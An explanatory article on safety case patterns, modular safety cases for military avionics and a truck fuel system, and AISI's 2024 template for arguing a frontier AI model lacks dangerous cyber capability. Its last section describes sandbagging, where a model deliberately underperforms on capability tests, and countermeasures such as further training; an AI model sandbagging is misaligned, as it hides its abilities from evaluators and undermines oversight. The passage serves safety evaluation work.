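# Safety case patterns, modular safety cases and the AI safety case templates that followed

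## What is a safety case pattern, and how is one used?

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it in much the same way in Defence Standard 00-56, which also requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. In Britain, the developer of a new nuclear, railway or defence system generally needs a safety case before the system can go into service.

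A safety case pattern is a reusable fragment of such an argument, with blanks to fill in and a written account of when the fragment applies. Kelly and McDermid, two computer scientists at the University of York, introduced the idea in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (1997). York researchers later worked out how to divide a whole safety case into modules that can change separately. Since 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has published argument templates for the most capable AI systems.

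### How engineers draw a safety argument

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, trace the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and most of the theory to the 1990s. European regulators had long relied on prescriptive codes. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes how responsibility then shifted to developers and operators, who had to argue that their systems were acceptably safe. His lecture slides, *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011), list some of the accidents that prompted this change: the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash.

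Early safety cases were almost entirely prose, which made their arguments hard to find. To address this, researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for safety arguments. According to the university's account, *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly. But industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with goal hierarchies from software requirements work. By 2013 the consultancy Adelard, which sells a tool for drawing GSN diagrams, was reporting that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN.

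Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns* introduces GSN with a control system that has three known hazards. The top goal, or claim, is that the control system is safe. Narrower goals sit below it, such as the claim that one hazard has a probability under one in a million per year. A solution refers to evidence, here a fault tree analysis, which identifies the combinations of component failures that would cause the hazard. Context boxes hold the list of hazards and the agreed limits on risk. A justification explains that the one-in-a-million figure is used because it is the limit for catastrophic hazards. GSN also has strategies, which explain how a set of sub-goals supports the goal above them ("argue over each hazard in turn", say), and assumptions, which are statements offered without support, such as that the list of hazards is complete.

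Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a simpler notation from Adelard, uses arguments to link claims to sub-claims and evidence. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), working at Adelard, set out their own approach in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*.

A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) states explicitly that an arrow from a goal to a sub-goal shows only that the writer thinks the sub-goal supports the goal. Under the same standard, context attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it, and the writer need not repeat it lower down. Anyone who reuses only a lower branch can therefore omit conditions that its claims depend on.

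### From cut and paste to patterns

Engineers were reusing safety arguments well before anyone had a theory of reuse, by copying text from one project's safety case into the next. Kelly and McDermid thought this potentially dangerous, mainly because an argument's context may differ between projects. For example, a failure rate that holds for a machine running eight hours a day may not hold for one that runs continuously, but the copied text looks equally convincing in both safety cases.

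Copying also leaves no record of where text has been reused. If an assessor finds a fault in one safety case, nobody can tell which other cases contain the same paragraph, so the fault stays in them and may spread to new ones. Kelly and McDermid also complained of two management problems. Projects benefited from earlier work only if someone happened to remember it, and when experienced people left, their knowledge of what made an argument succeed was lost.

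Kelly and McDermid turned to architecture for a better method. Christopher Alexander, an architect and design theorist, had tried to write down what makes recurring features of buildings work. Following his approach, they contrast two courtyards. People use the one that has a path through it, something to look at from the bench, and an opening that lets in light and a view. The other has three solid walls and gives people no reason to enter. Software designers had already borrowed Alexander's idea to describe recurring arrangements of program code. Erich Gamma and three co-authors had given it a fixed set of headings for recording a pattern's purpose, the conditions for using it and the consequences of doing so.

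Kelly and McDermid adopted both the idea and the headings. They wanted a recipe book of argument fragments, not whole reusable safety cases or rules that every case must obey. Each fragment would have enough documentation to stop an engineer from using it in the wrong place.

### The functional breakdown pattern

Ordinary GSN describes the argument for one system. Kelly and McDermid added a few symbols to the notation to describe an argument that many systems could share. Their functional breakdown pattern uses most of these symbols.

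The pattern's top goal is "{System X} is safe". The curly brackets mark a blank, and a small triangle under the box shows that the engineer must fill it in. The strategy is to argue over each of the *n* system functions that affect safety, and a context box lists them. A solid ball labelled *n* on the arrow below means that the goal "{Function Y} is safe" appears once for each function. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the engineer still has to argue for it. A solid diamond marks a choice between branches. The current standard also uses a hollow ball to mark an optional branch.

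In this pattern, the engineer must choose between showing that the functions are independent of one another and showing that their interactions are harmless. Without one of these claims the argument is invalid, because a system can be dangerous even when each of its functions is safe on its own. For example, a metal press may have one function that opens the guard when the ram is at rest, so that the operator can take out the finished part, and another that moves the ram in small steps to clear a jam. The jam-clearing function is harmless while the guard is closed, but if it can start while the guard is open, the operator may lose a hand. An engineer who checked the two functions separately would have judged both safe.

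The work also grows quickly, because a system with *n* functions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of them. Ten functions make 45 pairs, not counting cases where three functions act together. Proving independence may take less work where the design allows it. Neither branch covers a function that is missing from the list, so the list needs to be backed by a hazard analysis.

### The ALARP pattern, worked through

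Kelly and McDermid documented one pattern in full, which concerns the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to Gleirscher and Kugele's *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), regulators in Britain and Australia require developers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The top goal is that the developers have dealt with the system's hazards in accordance with this principle. Three claims support it, one for each class of risk:

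- No intolerable risk remains in the system.
- Every tolerable risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The risk from every remaining hazard is negligible.

The argument has no definite meaning until the engineer supplies five pieces of context: the list of hazards with the risk of each, and definitions of "intolerable", "tolerable", "negligible" and "disproportionate". Kelly and McDermid suggest risk categories from A to D, with A intolerable, B and C tolerable, and D negligible.

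If no hazard was ever intolerable, the hazard log is enough evidence for the claim about intolerable risks. Otherwise, the engineer argues for each intolerable hazard that it can no longer occur or that its risk is now tolerable or negligible. A hazard whose risk is now tolerable needs the same three claims as any other tolerable hazard: that its presence is necessary for some benefit, that the developers have taken measures against it, and that further measures would be disproportionately expensive.

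The table applies the pattern to an invented industrial press with six hazards. The hazards and their classes do not come from a real safety case.

| Hazard (invented) | Class at the start | Claims the pattern supplies | What the engineer must still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ram comes down on the operator's hand | Intolerable | The risk is now tolerable; then the three claims for a tolerable risk | That the new guard works, how often it will fail, and that a better one would cost too much |
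| Broken die throws out fragments | Tolerable | Necessary for a benefit; measures taken; more would be disproportionate | Strength tests on the screen, and the cost and effect of a thicker one |
| Noise damages hearing | Tolerable | The same three claims | Noise measurements, and the cost and effect of an enclosure |
| Warm motor casing, pinch point at the parts tray, sharp edge on a cover | Negligible (all three) | The risk is negligible, once for each hazard | An estimate of likelihood and severity for each |

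Suppose the makers fit a guard that stops the press whenever it is open, and claim that the risk to hands is now tolerable. They then have 3 × 3 + 1 + 3 = 13 claims to prove: three for each of the three tolerable hazards, one that the guard reduced the risk, and three about negligible hazards. If the makers had instead redesigned the press so that no hand could reach the ram, they would have eliminated the hazard, and the total would be 2 × 3 + 1 + 3 = 10.

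None of the 13 comes with its evidence. One is the claim that a thicker screen against die fragments would be disproportionate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the screen would cost £30,000 and avert harm worth £1,000 over the life of the press. Whether a cost of thirty times the benefit is disproportionate depends on how the engineer defined the word in the context box, because the pattern provides the box but doesn't set a number.

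Filling in a pattern therefore takes considerable work, and engineers still do most of it by hand. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) calls the process error-prone and cites an estimate that the case for one air traffic control system may run to over 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. The researchers had two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, fill in patterns instead. The models could produce arguments that followed a given pattern, but they missed some of its finer relationships and did less well than human experts. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones can do.

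### Why the diagram is only half of a pattern

Kelly and McDermid insist that a pattern needs a written description as well as a GSN diagram with blanks in it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group kept this requirement in its 2021 standard, which lists the topics the description should cover, including the pattern's name, intent, motivation, structure, applicability and consequences. Kelly and McDermid thought the most important entry for safety may be the one on where *not* to use the pattern.

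The written part of the ALARP pattern contains information that the diagram does not. Its applicability entry limits the pattern to settings where people accept ALARP as the way to reason about risk, so a regulator who works to a fixed numerical limit might find the whole argument irrelevant. Under possible pitfalls, Kelly and McDermid warn that the three definitions of risk may leave a gap. If the invented press had a hazard that no definition covered, the hazard would not appear in any branch, but the diagram would still look complete. They also warn that without an agreed point at which to stop reducing risk, a team may spend heavily on one hazard and lightly on another of the same size.

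The published description is incomplete and contains an error. Its entry for examples reads "TBD", and its entry for known uses names an industrial press safety argument without reproducing it, so readers had no completed example to learn from. One instruction also has "tolerable" where the logic needs "intolerable". Read literally, it would let an engineer cite the hazard log as proof that no intolerable risk remains, on the grounds that no *tolerable* risk was ever present. A careful engineer would notice, but a mistake in a pattern spreads to everyone who uses it, which was also the complaint about cut and paste. Patterns are an improvement because they have names, so a safety case that cites a faulty one can be found and corrected.

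### The York trial of 2011

Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis contained a catalogue of patterns. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly say these patterns were useful but unconnected, and that none were specific to software. A later York thesis by Rob Weaver connected its patterns and covered software, but it concentrated on known failure modes and left little room for new kinds of design. Hawkins and Kelly wrote five patterns that join into a single argument and assume no particular way of developing software.

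Their catalogue follows a design down through its tiers, for example from the software architecture to the detailed design to the source code. At every tier the developer must argue that:

- the software meets its safety requirements;
- those requirements suit this tier and trace back to the tier above;
- the design work at this tier has introduced no hazardous errors;
- the developers know what could go wrong at this tier and have dealt with it.

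For each safety requirement, the developer offers evidence at the current tier, passes the requirement down to the next tier, or does both. The developer then applies the same pattern at the next tier.

In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2011), Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues reported on applying the catalogue to two systems. They had four criteria: software teams should find the patterns easy to understand and apply, the patterns should fit any safety-critical software, the resulting argument should focus on how software contributes to hazards, and a reader should be able to judge easily whether the argument is sufficient.

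One system was the Wildcat, a prototype driverless all-terrain vehicle from BAE Systems. The researchers who built the argument had never used the patterns and had little experience of safety cases. They addressed one problem, a collision after the vehicle loses its satellite positioning signal, and stopped at the point where a real case would present its evidence. Their existing requirement was that the vehicle keep to its last good path until the signal returned. It did not specify whether software or hardware was responsible, and it did not mention a hazard. The patterns start from the software's contribution to a hazard, so the researchers had to rewrite the requirement as a failure: the software does not plan a safe path when the signal is lost or blocked. They were confused at first, but the rewritten version gave them a definite place to start.

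The other system was aircraft software in which a safety monitor checks every critical output and vetoes any that would break a set of formally specified safety properties. The patterns exposed a gap in the middle of the design. The developers had system tests against the safety properties at the top and mathematical analysis of the source code at the bottom, but their unit tests of individual software classes showed only that the code matched its design specification. Nothing showed that the design of the classes captured the safety properties, so a class could pass all its tests and still be unsafe. The development team also remarked that much of their attention went to general quality work with no direct bearing on a particular hazard.

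The two specific findings are the best part of the paper. The general conclusion, that the patterns have all four desired qualities, goes well beyond them. Hawkins and Kelly, who wrote the catalogue, were two of the paper's four authors. The trial had no comparison group, and the paper gives no measurements of time taken or errors caught. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that without the patterns the gaps might have been found only later, which is plausible, but an experienced reviewer might have found them just as early without the patterns. The paper is also inconsistent on ease of use. Its abstract mentions difficulties for people new to the approach, while its conclusion cites the newcomers on the vehicle project as proof that the patterns are fairly easy to understand.

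### Evidence from outside York

There is little independent evidence that patterns make safety arguments better. The most informative study is Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz's *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue* (2017). They searched the literature, examined 31 sources closely and put 45 patterns into an online tool. They then worked three patterns into an existing safety case for a patient-controlled pain relief pump, an argument of about 750 elements written without patterns. One of the three required definitions of the pump's intended use and environment, neither of which the original case had stated explicitly. This was a serious omission, because a safety case is meant to show that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

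Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz had not invented the patterns, so their results provide some outside support. However, they were testing their own catalogue and judged the improvement themselves, and they too had no comparison group. They also write that practitioners now use patterns widely, citing three papers, one of which is the York trial.

Other evaluations are small or were run by the people who devised the patterns. Yamamoto and Matsuno (2013), in *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case*, tried patterns on a system for managing network devices, after seeing where Japanese software engineers went wrong in building assurance cases. Yamamoto (2014), in *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow*, tested a set of his own patterns on a smart card system. For *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017), master's students applied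 a new pattern in their coursework, while an experiment with working safety engineers was still only planned.

Surveys of the field are no more encouraging. Gleirscher and Kugele reviewed about two decades of work and found a lack of research on how patterns improve claims about safety. Habli and colleagues, two of whom had taken part in the York trial, wrote in 2020 that very little reuse of patterns had been reported, particularly between organisations. They attributed this mainly to how few people publish their experiences, so patterns may be used more widely than the literature shows. They also judged the evidence for the value of safety cases as a whole to be poor. Without an accepted measure of a good safety case, nobody can measure how much a pattern improves one. The York and Gdańsk studies do provide evidence that a pattern can work as a checklist, because in all three systems the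 engineers found something missing or badly stated when they came to fill in a blank.

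## How do modular safety cases contain the effects of change?

Patterns help engineers write a safety argument, but software changes can later undermine it. Military aircraft stay in service for decades, and their software changes many times. Engineers divide a safety case into modules in the hope of limiting how much of it they must re-examine after each change.

### Why small changes were expensive

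A changed aircraft system must be certified again before it can return to service. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertification depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The aerospace companies behind the paper based this conclusion on their own analysis, and the paper gives no figures.

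A conventional safety case is a single argument about one fixed version of the system. Much of that argument may have nothing to do with a given change, but without agreed boundaries inside it, engineers find it hard to justify leaving any part unexamined.

The companies wanted the cost of recertification to be proportional to the size of the change instead. Suppose, using invented figures, that the original certification cost £10 million and a change affects 5% of the system. Conventional recertification might cost close to £10 million. If the cost were proportional to the change, it would be nearer £500,000, plus the cost of showing that the other 95% is unaffected. The argument for modular safety cases depends on keeping that extra cost small.

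### Kelly's proposal

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) discusses integrated modular avionics, in which many aircraft functions run as applications on shared computers. Engineers can add an application, move it to another processor or replace the hardware with another vendor's. A safety case covering every possible arrangement would be far too expensive for all but the smallest systems, while a case covering only one would lose this flexibility. Kelly proposed dividing the safety case in the same way as the system.

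Each part, or module, has a declared interface that lists the claims the module supports, the evidence and context it uses, and any claims that still need support from elsewhere. The module's author marks some goals as public so other modules can rely on them. The remaining goals are private, and the author can revise them without affecting other modules.

Context is an exception to this privacy. Kelly wanted the interface to show all of a module's context, however deep in the argument it appears, because hidden assumptions make reuse dangerous. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which crashed in 1996 after its developers reused software from Ariane 4 without revisiting the assumptions behind it.

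Kelly also added a symbol called an away goal, which refers to a goal that another module supports. In a functional breakdown, for example, the author can cite the claim of independence through an away goal and leave the supporting argument in a separate module.

To join two modules, engineers match the claims that need support in one with public goals in the other. They then check that the two modules' context and evidence are consistent and that every cross-reference points to something that exists. Finally, they write a safety case contract, which records how a claim in one module supports a claim in another and why their contexts are compatible. Kelly's contract was a table listing the modules, the matched goals, the context and evidence judged consistent, and the cross-references.

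If a revised module still meets its contracts, the other modules can stay as they are. Kelly illustrates this with a system that runs two applications, A and B. Its safety case has one module for the whole system, one for each application, and one for the interactions between A and B.

| Change | Modules that engineers must revise | Kelly's term |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A, but keep everything that other modules rely on | A | Local |
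| Rewrite A so that it interacts differently with B | A and interactions; B is unaffected if the interactions module can still support the same claims | Non-local |
| Change the computer's memory management so that applications could interfere in new ways | Interactions, probably A and B, and possibly the whole-system module | Architectural |

In the last row the modules save little work, because every application relied on the part that changed. Engineers can reason about applications separately only to the extent that the computer keeps them separate. They also can't assemble a complete safety case just by combining the modules for individual components, so Kelly gave the components' combined effects their own modules.

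He also advised that a claim needing outside support should name the result, such as separation of memory, and leave open how the computer achieves it. The claim should state the least that the author will accept, because other modules can meet a minimum more easily than an ideal. Authors should avoid narrow context where they can. If one module assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another assumes 20–30°C, both assumptions hold only at exactly 20°C.

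### The trial on an aircraft mission computer

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium formed in 1979, tried Kelly's ideas with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. It wrote a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft that the ministry was then buying from BAE Systems. The group's members at the time of the 2007 report were BAE Systems, AgustaWestland, General Dynamics UK, GE Aviation and Selex S&AS.

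The aircraft project also produced a conventional safety case for the same software, which it could rely on if the modular version failed. If the method matured, the modular case could replace the conventional one.

The group began by predicting how the system would change over its life. New requirements might come from the ministry, air and ground crews, or regulators. Hardware and software tools would become obsolete, and faults would need fixing. There were too many possible combinations of changes to study, so the group's method shortlists them by likelihood, size, frequency, complexity and effect on safety.

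Engineers then draw the module boundaries so that each predicted change affects as few modules as possible. Fenn and colleagues report that this often involved compromise, because the best boundary for one change might be wrong for another or conflict with the best software design. They recommended revising the design and the safety case together until both were acceptable.

Engineers next record what each software component guarantees and what it depends on. Suppose component A provides guarantee G1 if dependency D1 holds, and component B provides guarantee G2 if D2 and D3 both hold. If G1 satisfies D2, then G2 ultimately depends on D1 and D3. Engineers can follow these chains through the whole system to see which guarantees a change might break.

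The method depends on a complete list of dependencies. If component B also needs a condition D4 that nobody recorded, a change could break D4 and engineers checking the records would see no effect on B. In the trial, engineers looked for dependencies by hand. The group judged this adequate for the level of assurance required, but thought that higher-risk systems would need a more formal method.

Engineers write an argument for each module from these records. A module about a software component often claims only that the component will behave as guaranteed, and makes no claim about safety. The safety argument appears once the engineers link the modules. Suppliers can therefore describe what their component does without guessing at the hazards of an aircraft they may know little about.

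The group preferred to link modules with contracts rather than away goals. An away goal names a specific goal in a specific module, so a change to the supporting argument may force engineers to edit the module that cites it. If a contract links the two modules, engineers can replace the supporting module and update only the contract.

### How a contract can fail

Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues give a worked example of a contract in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (2007). The applications module needs support for the claim that the computing architecture prevents undesired communications between applications. The architecture module has a public goal about partitioning, which means confining each application to its own share of the computer's memory and processing time. The contract uses the partitioning goal to support that claim and includes a justification of why the goal is sufficient.

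Before accepting the match, engineers must collect the context on both sides. For the claim about communications, this includes any context attached to it or inherited from goals higher up. For the partitioning goal, they must also look below it, because a restriction there may narrow what the argument establishes. In the example, one such restriction limits the argument to two partitions, p and q, but an engineer who read only the goal would think it covered every partition.

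If all the applications run in p and q, the contract may still hold. But if an upgrade puts a new application in a third partition, r, undesired communication could also occur between p and r and between q and r. The architecture argument covers only communication between p and q, so it no longer fully supports the claim about communications, even though the wording of both goals has not changed. Engineers would have to extend the partitioning argument to r or find other support for the two new pairs.

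The group first tried to record its contracts in Kelly's tables. It was unclear what the tables should cover, and they had no place for the reasoning that connected one goal to another. They were also separate from the GSN diagrams, so a reader of the argument could not see the links. The group worked with Kelly to replace the tables with small GSN arguments, which could include strategies and justifications. Each argument was placed in its own contract module.

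Fenn and colleagues also changed the test for context, because they thought that two independently written modules would almost never have matching context. For instance, the architecture module might refer to modes of the operating system that the applications module never mentioned. Engineers therefore have to show that the supporting goal satisfies the goal it supports within that goal's context, and that both sets of context can be true at once. GSN lets them make this argument, but the group had no general method for making it and listed the problem as needing further work.

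### When the approach pays

A modular safety case needs more analysis at the start than a conventional one. The group proposed five criteria for deciding whether the investment is worthwhile:

- **Predicted changes:** the likely changes would disturb less of a modular case than of a conventional one.
- **Reuse:** the developer can use components again in compatible contexts, and the savings exceed the cost of making their modules general enough.
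- **Modular design:** engineers can argue about the parts separately and show that they do not interfere with one another.
- **Bought-in components:** suppliers will provide a safety case module, or at least enough evidence for someone else to write one.
- **Size and complexity:** the system is large enough for changes to be expensive.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that dividing the case into modules costs an extra £3 million and saves £500,000 on each later change. The developer breaks even after six changes and loses £2 million if only two occur. The result depends heavily on the predictions made at the start, because a change that crosses module boundaries may save much less than £500,000.

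The group tried out its assessment process, based on these criteria, in a helicopter case study. It also warned that a suitable system could still run into trouble if the customer was unsupportive, the software tools were inadequate or there were too few trained staff.

### What the trial established

The trial showed that engineers could write a modular safety case for a real mission computer's software. It also revealed practical problems, including the weaknesses of contract tables. As the number of modules grew, the overall argument became hard to follow, so the group began placing modules inside other modules and hiding the inner ones from the rest of the case.

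The work did not show that the approach saves money. The group regarded a modular case as the first step towards incremental certification, in which engineers recertify only the parts that a change affects. That process was still under development in 2007. Fenn and colleagues describe the expected reduction in cost as an assertion and report no measured savings. The two parallel safety cases would have allowed engineers to test it by making the same change to the software, updating both cases and comparing the hours spent, but neither of the 2007 papers reports such a comparison.

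The mission computer was also a favourable choice because its architecture was already modular. But the trial may have understated the benefits in one respect. The engineers derived guarantees and dependencies from an existing design, and the group expected better results from planning the software and safety case together.

The group issued a fuller description of its process in 2012, after further trials. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat summarise it in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* (2015). Four of the eight steps cover the initial work, from predicting changes to joining the modules. In the other four, which follow a change, engineers assess its impact, rebuild the affected modules, join them again and appraise the result. The summary gives no figures for cost or time.

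The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group included contracts in its 2021 GSN standard, which allows a table for simple relationships and recommends a GSN contract where the match needs an argument. The standard also has engineers check whether the supporting goals are *sufficient*, which Kelly's original procedure did not list separately. The standard is evidence that contracts lasted, but not independent evidence that they work, since five of the main trial report's six authors contributed to it.

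### A test on a truck's fuel gauge

Jaradat and colleagues applied part of the 2012 process to a fuel-level system made by the Swedish truck manufacturer Scania. The system estimates how much fuel is left and warns the driver when the level falls below 7% of the tank's capacity. A wrong reading could be dangerous, because a truck that runs out of fuel may stop suddenly and lose its power steering and brakes.

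The researchers imagined one change, a new display of how far the truck could travel on its remaining fuel. To make room for it, engineers would merge the low-fuel warning into the software that estimates the fuel level. The researchers had divided the safety case into five modules and put the estimate and the warning in separate ones.

When they tried to work out what the change would affect, they found that the process description did not explain how to do it, and its example gave only the results. This is a serious gap because engineers need to know which parts are affected before they can limit their work to those parts.

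Jaradat and colleagues proposed labelling each piece of evidence with its version and the versions of everything used to produce it. If the software moves from version 3.2 to 3.3, engineers can search for tests that used the older version and mark them as suspect. The researchers did this by hand and left an automatic tool for later work.

They identified six affected items in three of the five modules, including all of the low-fuel warning module. Their list omits the fuel-estimation module, although that module's software would take over issuing the warning and its argument would presumably have to change too.

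The study provides little evidence of how well modules contain change. The researchers did not test safety case contracts, the group's main device for keeping modules apart, because they used away goals instead. They also put a boundary between two pieces of software that the predicted change would merge, although the process recommends choosing boundaries with predicted changes in mind. They acknowledge that a different division might have contained the change better, but they preferred not to constrain the system's designers unnecessarily.

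### Moving a component to another system

Containing a change within one aircraft is easier than reusing a component's safety evidence in another. Fenn (2013) draws this distinction in *Transferable Safety*, a set of slides written at BAE Systems. The working group had tried to describe the gap that a component would leave if engineers removed it from a particular system, because any replacement had to fit that gap. Fenn now wanted to describe the component itself, so that engineers could use it in completely different safety cases.

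Engineers can describe a gap knowing only what the surrounding system requires. Describing a component for use anywhere is harder, because they need to know which of its properties might matter in systems they have never seen. Fenn considers context central to this difficulty. The missing information is often something the original designer thought too obvious to record, because everyone on the first project worked the same way.

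Fenn gives the example of software that engineers have tested and certified on one aircraft. The software must do exactly the same job on a variant of that aircraft, but with a different compiler, a faster processor or a different task-scheduling policy. She asks which evidence would still be valid in each case. A change of compiler, for instance, might invalidate tests of the compiled program but not a review of the source code. A faster processor could disrupt the program's timing even if its calculations stayed correct.

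Differences between regulators add to the problem. Fenn compares British military rules with civil aviation rules. Both require developers to identify possible harm, rate its severity, reduce its likelihood and decide how much assurance they need. The military standard covers every sequence of events that could lead to an accident and gives credit for measures that stop a hazard from causing an accident. The civil rules rate severity by the *expected* accident and allow a lower level of assurance only where independent systems provide protection. A supplier could therefore have sound evidence for a civil aircraft radio that does not cover everything a military assessor needs.

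Fenn's short-term remedies were a standard template for safety information about reusable components and a checklist of the context that engineers can anticipate. She also wondered whether too much context might be as bad as too little. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group was still recommending checklists in 2021, when it described recording context as "perhaps the most critical aspect" of using modular GSN effectively. Checklists can catch familiar mistakes, such as two components using different units, but the working group warned that subtler mismatches also occur and advised engineers to think carefully about them.

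## How does AISI's template work, and where did it come from?

In November 2024, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a template for a safety argument about AI models in general. AISI uses "template" to mean a general argument structure for part of an AI safety case, which a developer completes for a real system. Writing such an argument is similar to Fenn's problem of describing a component for use in systems its designers had never seen, because each developer who uses the argument will have a different model.

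Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't good enough at hacking. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. They chose it because it is the simplest and best understood kind. Developers were already relying on inability arguments, often without writing them down, when they tested a model for dangerous skills, found little and released it.

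### One branch from top to bottom

A complete safety case would claim that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk. The developer would divide that claim by type of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the system. Goemans and colleagues develop only the claim about cyberattacks.

The template first separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. Capability tests support only the claim about conventional attacks, because nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer offers evidence that it will watch for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the system offline in an emergency.

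For those, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The worked example is a "technical non-expert" who tries to find and exploit weaknesses in the software of critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply. This person might be a data analyst or engineer with little knowledge of cybersecurity, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer claims that the AI system cannot raise such a person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has the same resources but one to three years of professional experience. The developer should test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

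Testers can't let a data analyst attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. In the example, these are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the solver can find vulnerabilities, and the other tests whether the solver can exploit them. A computer can mark both sets by checking whether the solver found the string.

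The pass marks should be based on how well people do on the tasks. Suppose, using invented figures, that non-experts with only an internet search solve 10% of the discovery tasks, apprentices solve 40%, and non-experts who also use the AI system solve 25%. The system has more than doubled the non-experts' success, but the claim still holds because help counts as "uplift" only if it moves someone to a higher tier of attacker. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework deals with attackers' skill and doesn't cover AI that makes attacks larger or more frequent.

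The developer next chooses how to run the tasks. Testers can measure how well people do the tasks using the AI system, let the system work alone as an agent, or have a person supervise the agent and give it hints. One method may not be enough, because an attacker who can program might do better by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

The bottom of the branch contains the results, for example that the system scored no higher than an apprentice on the discovery tasks. The developer still has to show that a low score means low ability. The testers may not have tried hard enough, which Goemans and colleagues call prosaic underelicitation. The system may also have underperformed deliberately, which AI researchers call sandbagging. To account for skilled attackers, the template calls for the best available testing: giving the model tools, training it further on examples of success,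 and continuing until more effort brings little improvement.

### Where the assumptions go

This branch relies mainly on two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition divides a claim into narrower ones, as when the developer divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, as when the developer tests a model on practice challenges to learn how it would perform against real infrastructure. Each needs a side-claim stating what must be true for the step to work.

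| Step | Side-claim | Support suggested in the template |
|---|---|---|
| From cyber risk to conventional and novel attacks | The two kinds cover every cyberattack | None |
| From conventional attacks to risk models | The developer has chosen the right risk models | Risk modelling by outside authorities, or their checks on the developer's own |
| From a risk model to proxy tasks | The tasks and pass marks reflect real attacking ability | Experiments with people; expert judgement |
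| From proxy tasks to ways of running them | The chosen methods suit the risk model | Expert input |
| From a test to its result | The testers drew out as much capability as the risk model requires | Test records, independent review, further training of the model |

Goemans and colleagues assume three side-claims without evidence. One is in the first row of the table. The second is that only the proxies' choice of tasks and pass marks matter, and the third is that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

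They regard the assumption about conventional and novel attacks as true by logic, because the two are opposites. But their definitions leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack uses speculative AI capabilities and currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but nobody has yet seen in a real attack is neither, so no branch of the argument covers it. A developer could close the gap by defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional. The risk classes in the ALARP pattern can leave the same sort of gap.

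The side-claim about proxy tasks is harder to fix because the supporting data are difficult to collect. People in an experiment may lack the motivation of real attackers and face different practical constraints. Goemans and colleagues say a shortage of reliable data of this kind makes an inability argument less credible.

They also attach defeaters to the argument, which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so a developer could miss a serious risk model. A hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators and get better performance from the same model.

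The template suggests responses to some of these defeaters. Outsiders can check the choice of tasks, and the developer can work with national cybersecurity authorities. To guard against attackers with better data, the developer in the invented example might set the limit at 30% instead of 40%, which leaves room for improvement after release. Goemans and colleagues leave two other defeaters to a full safety case: harm from a novel attack might spread before the developer can react, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

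The main evidence on sandbagging comes from training the model further on examples of completed tasks. This training should bring out any ability the model is hiding, unless the examples are poor or the model's abilities have jumped suddenly. Goemans and colleagues judged it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could deceive their testers this way, and thought sandbagging less relevant to a case about human misuse.

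The template treats each claim as either true or false, although a real developer would be more confident in some than in others. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work could give each claim a probability. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

### Why there is no number at the top

The template sets no numerical limit on cyber risk because Goemans and colleagues thought that nobody could yet measure such a risk reliably, and that linking test scores to a number would suggest false precision. They conceded that the word "unacceptable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. How much risk to accept also depends on the system's benefits, and they left that decision to others.

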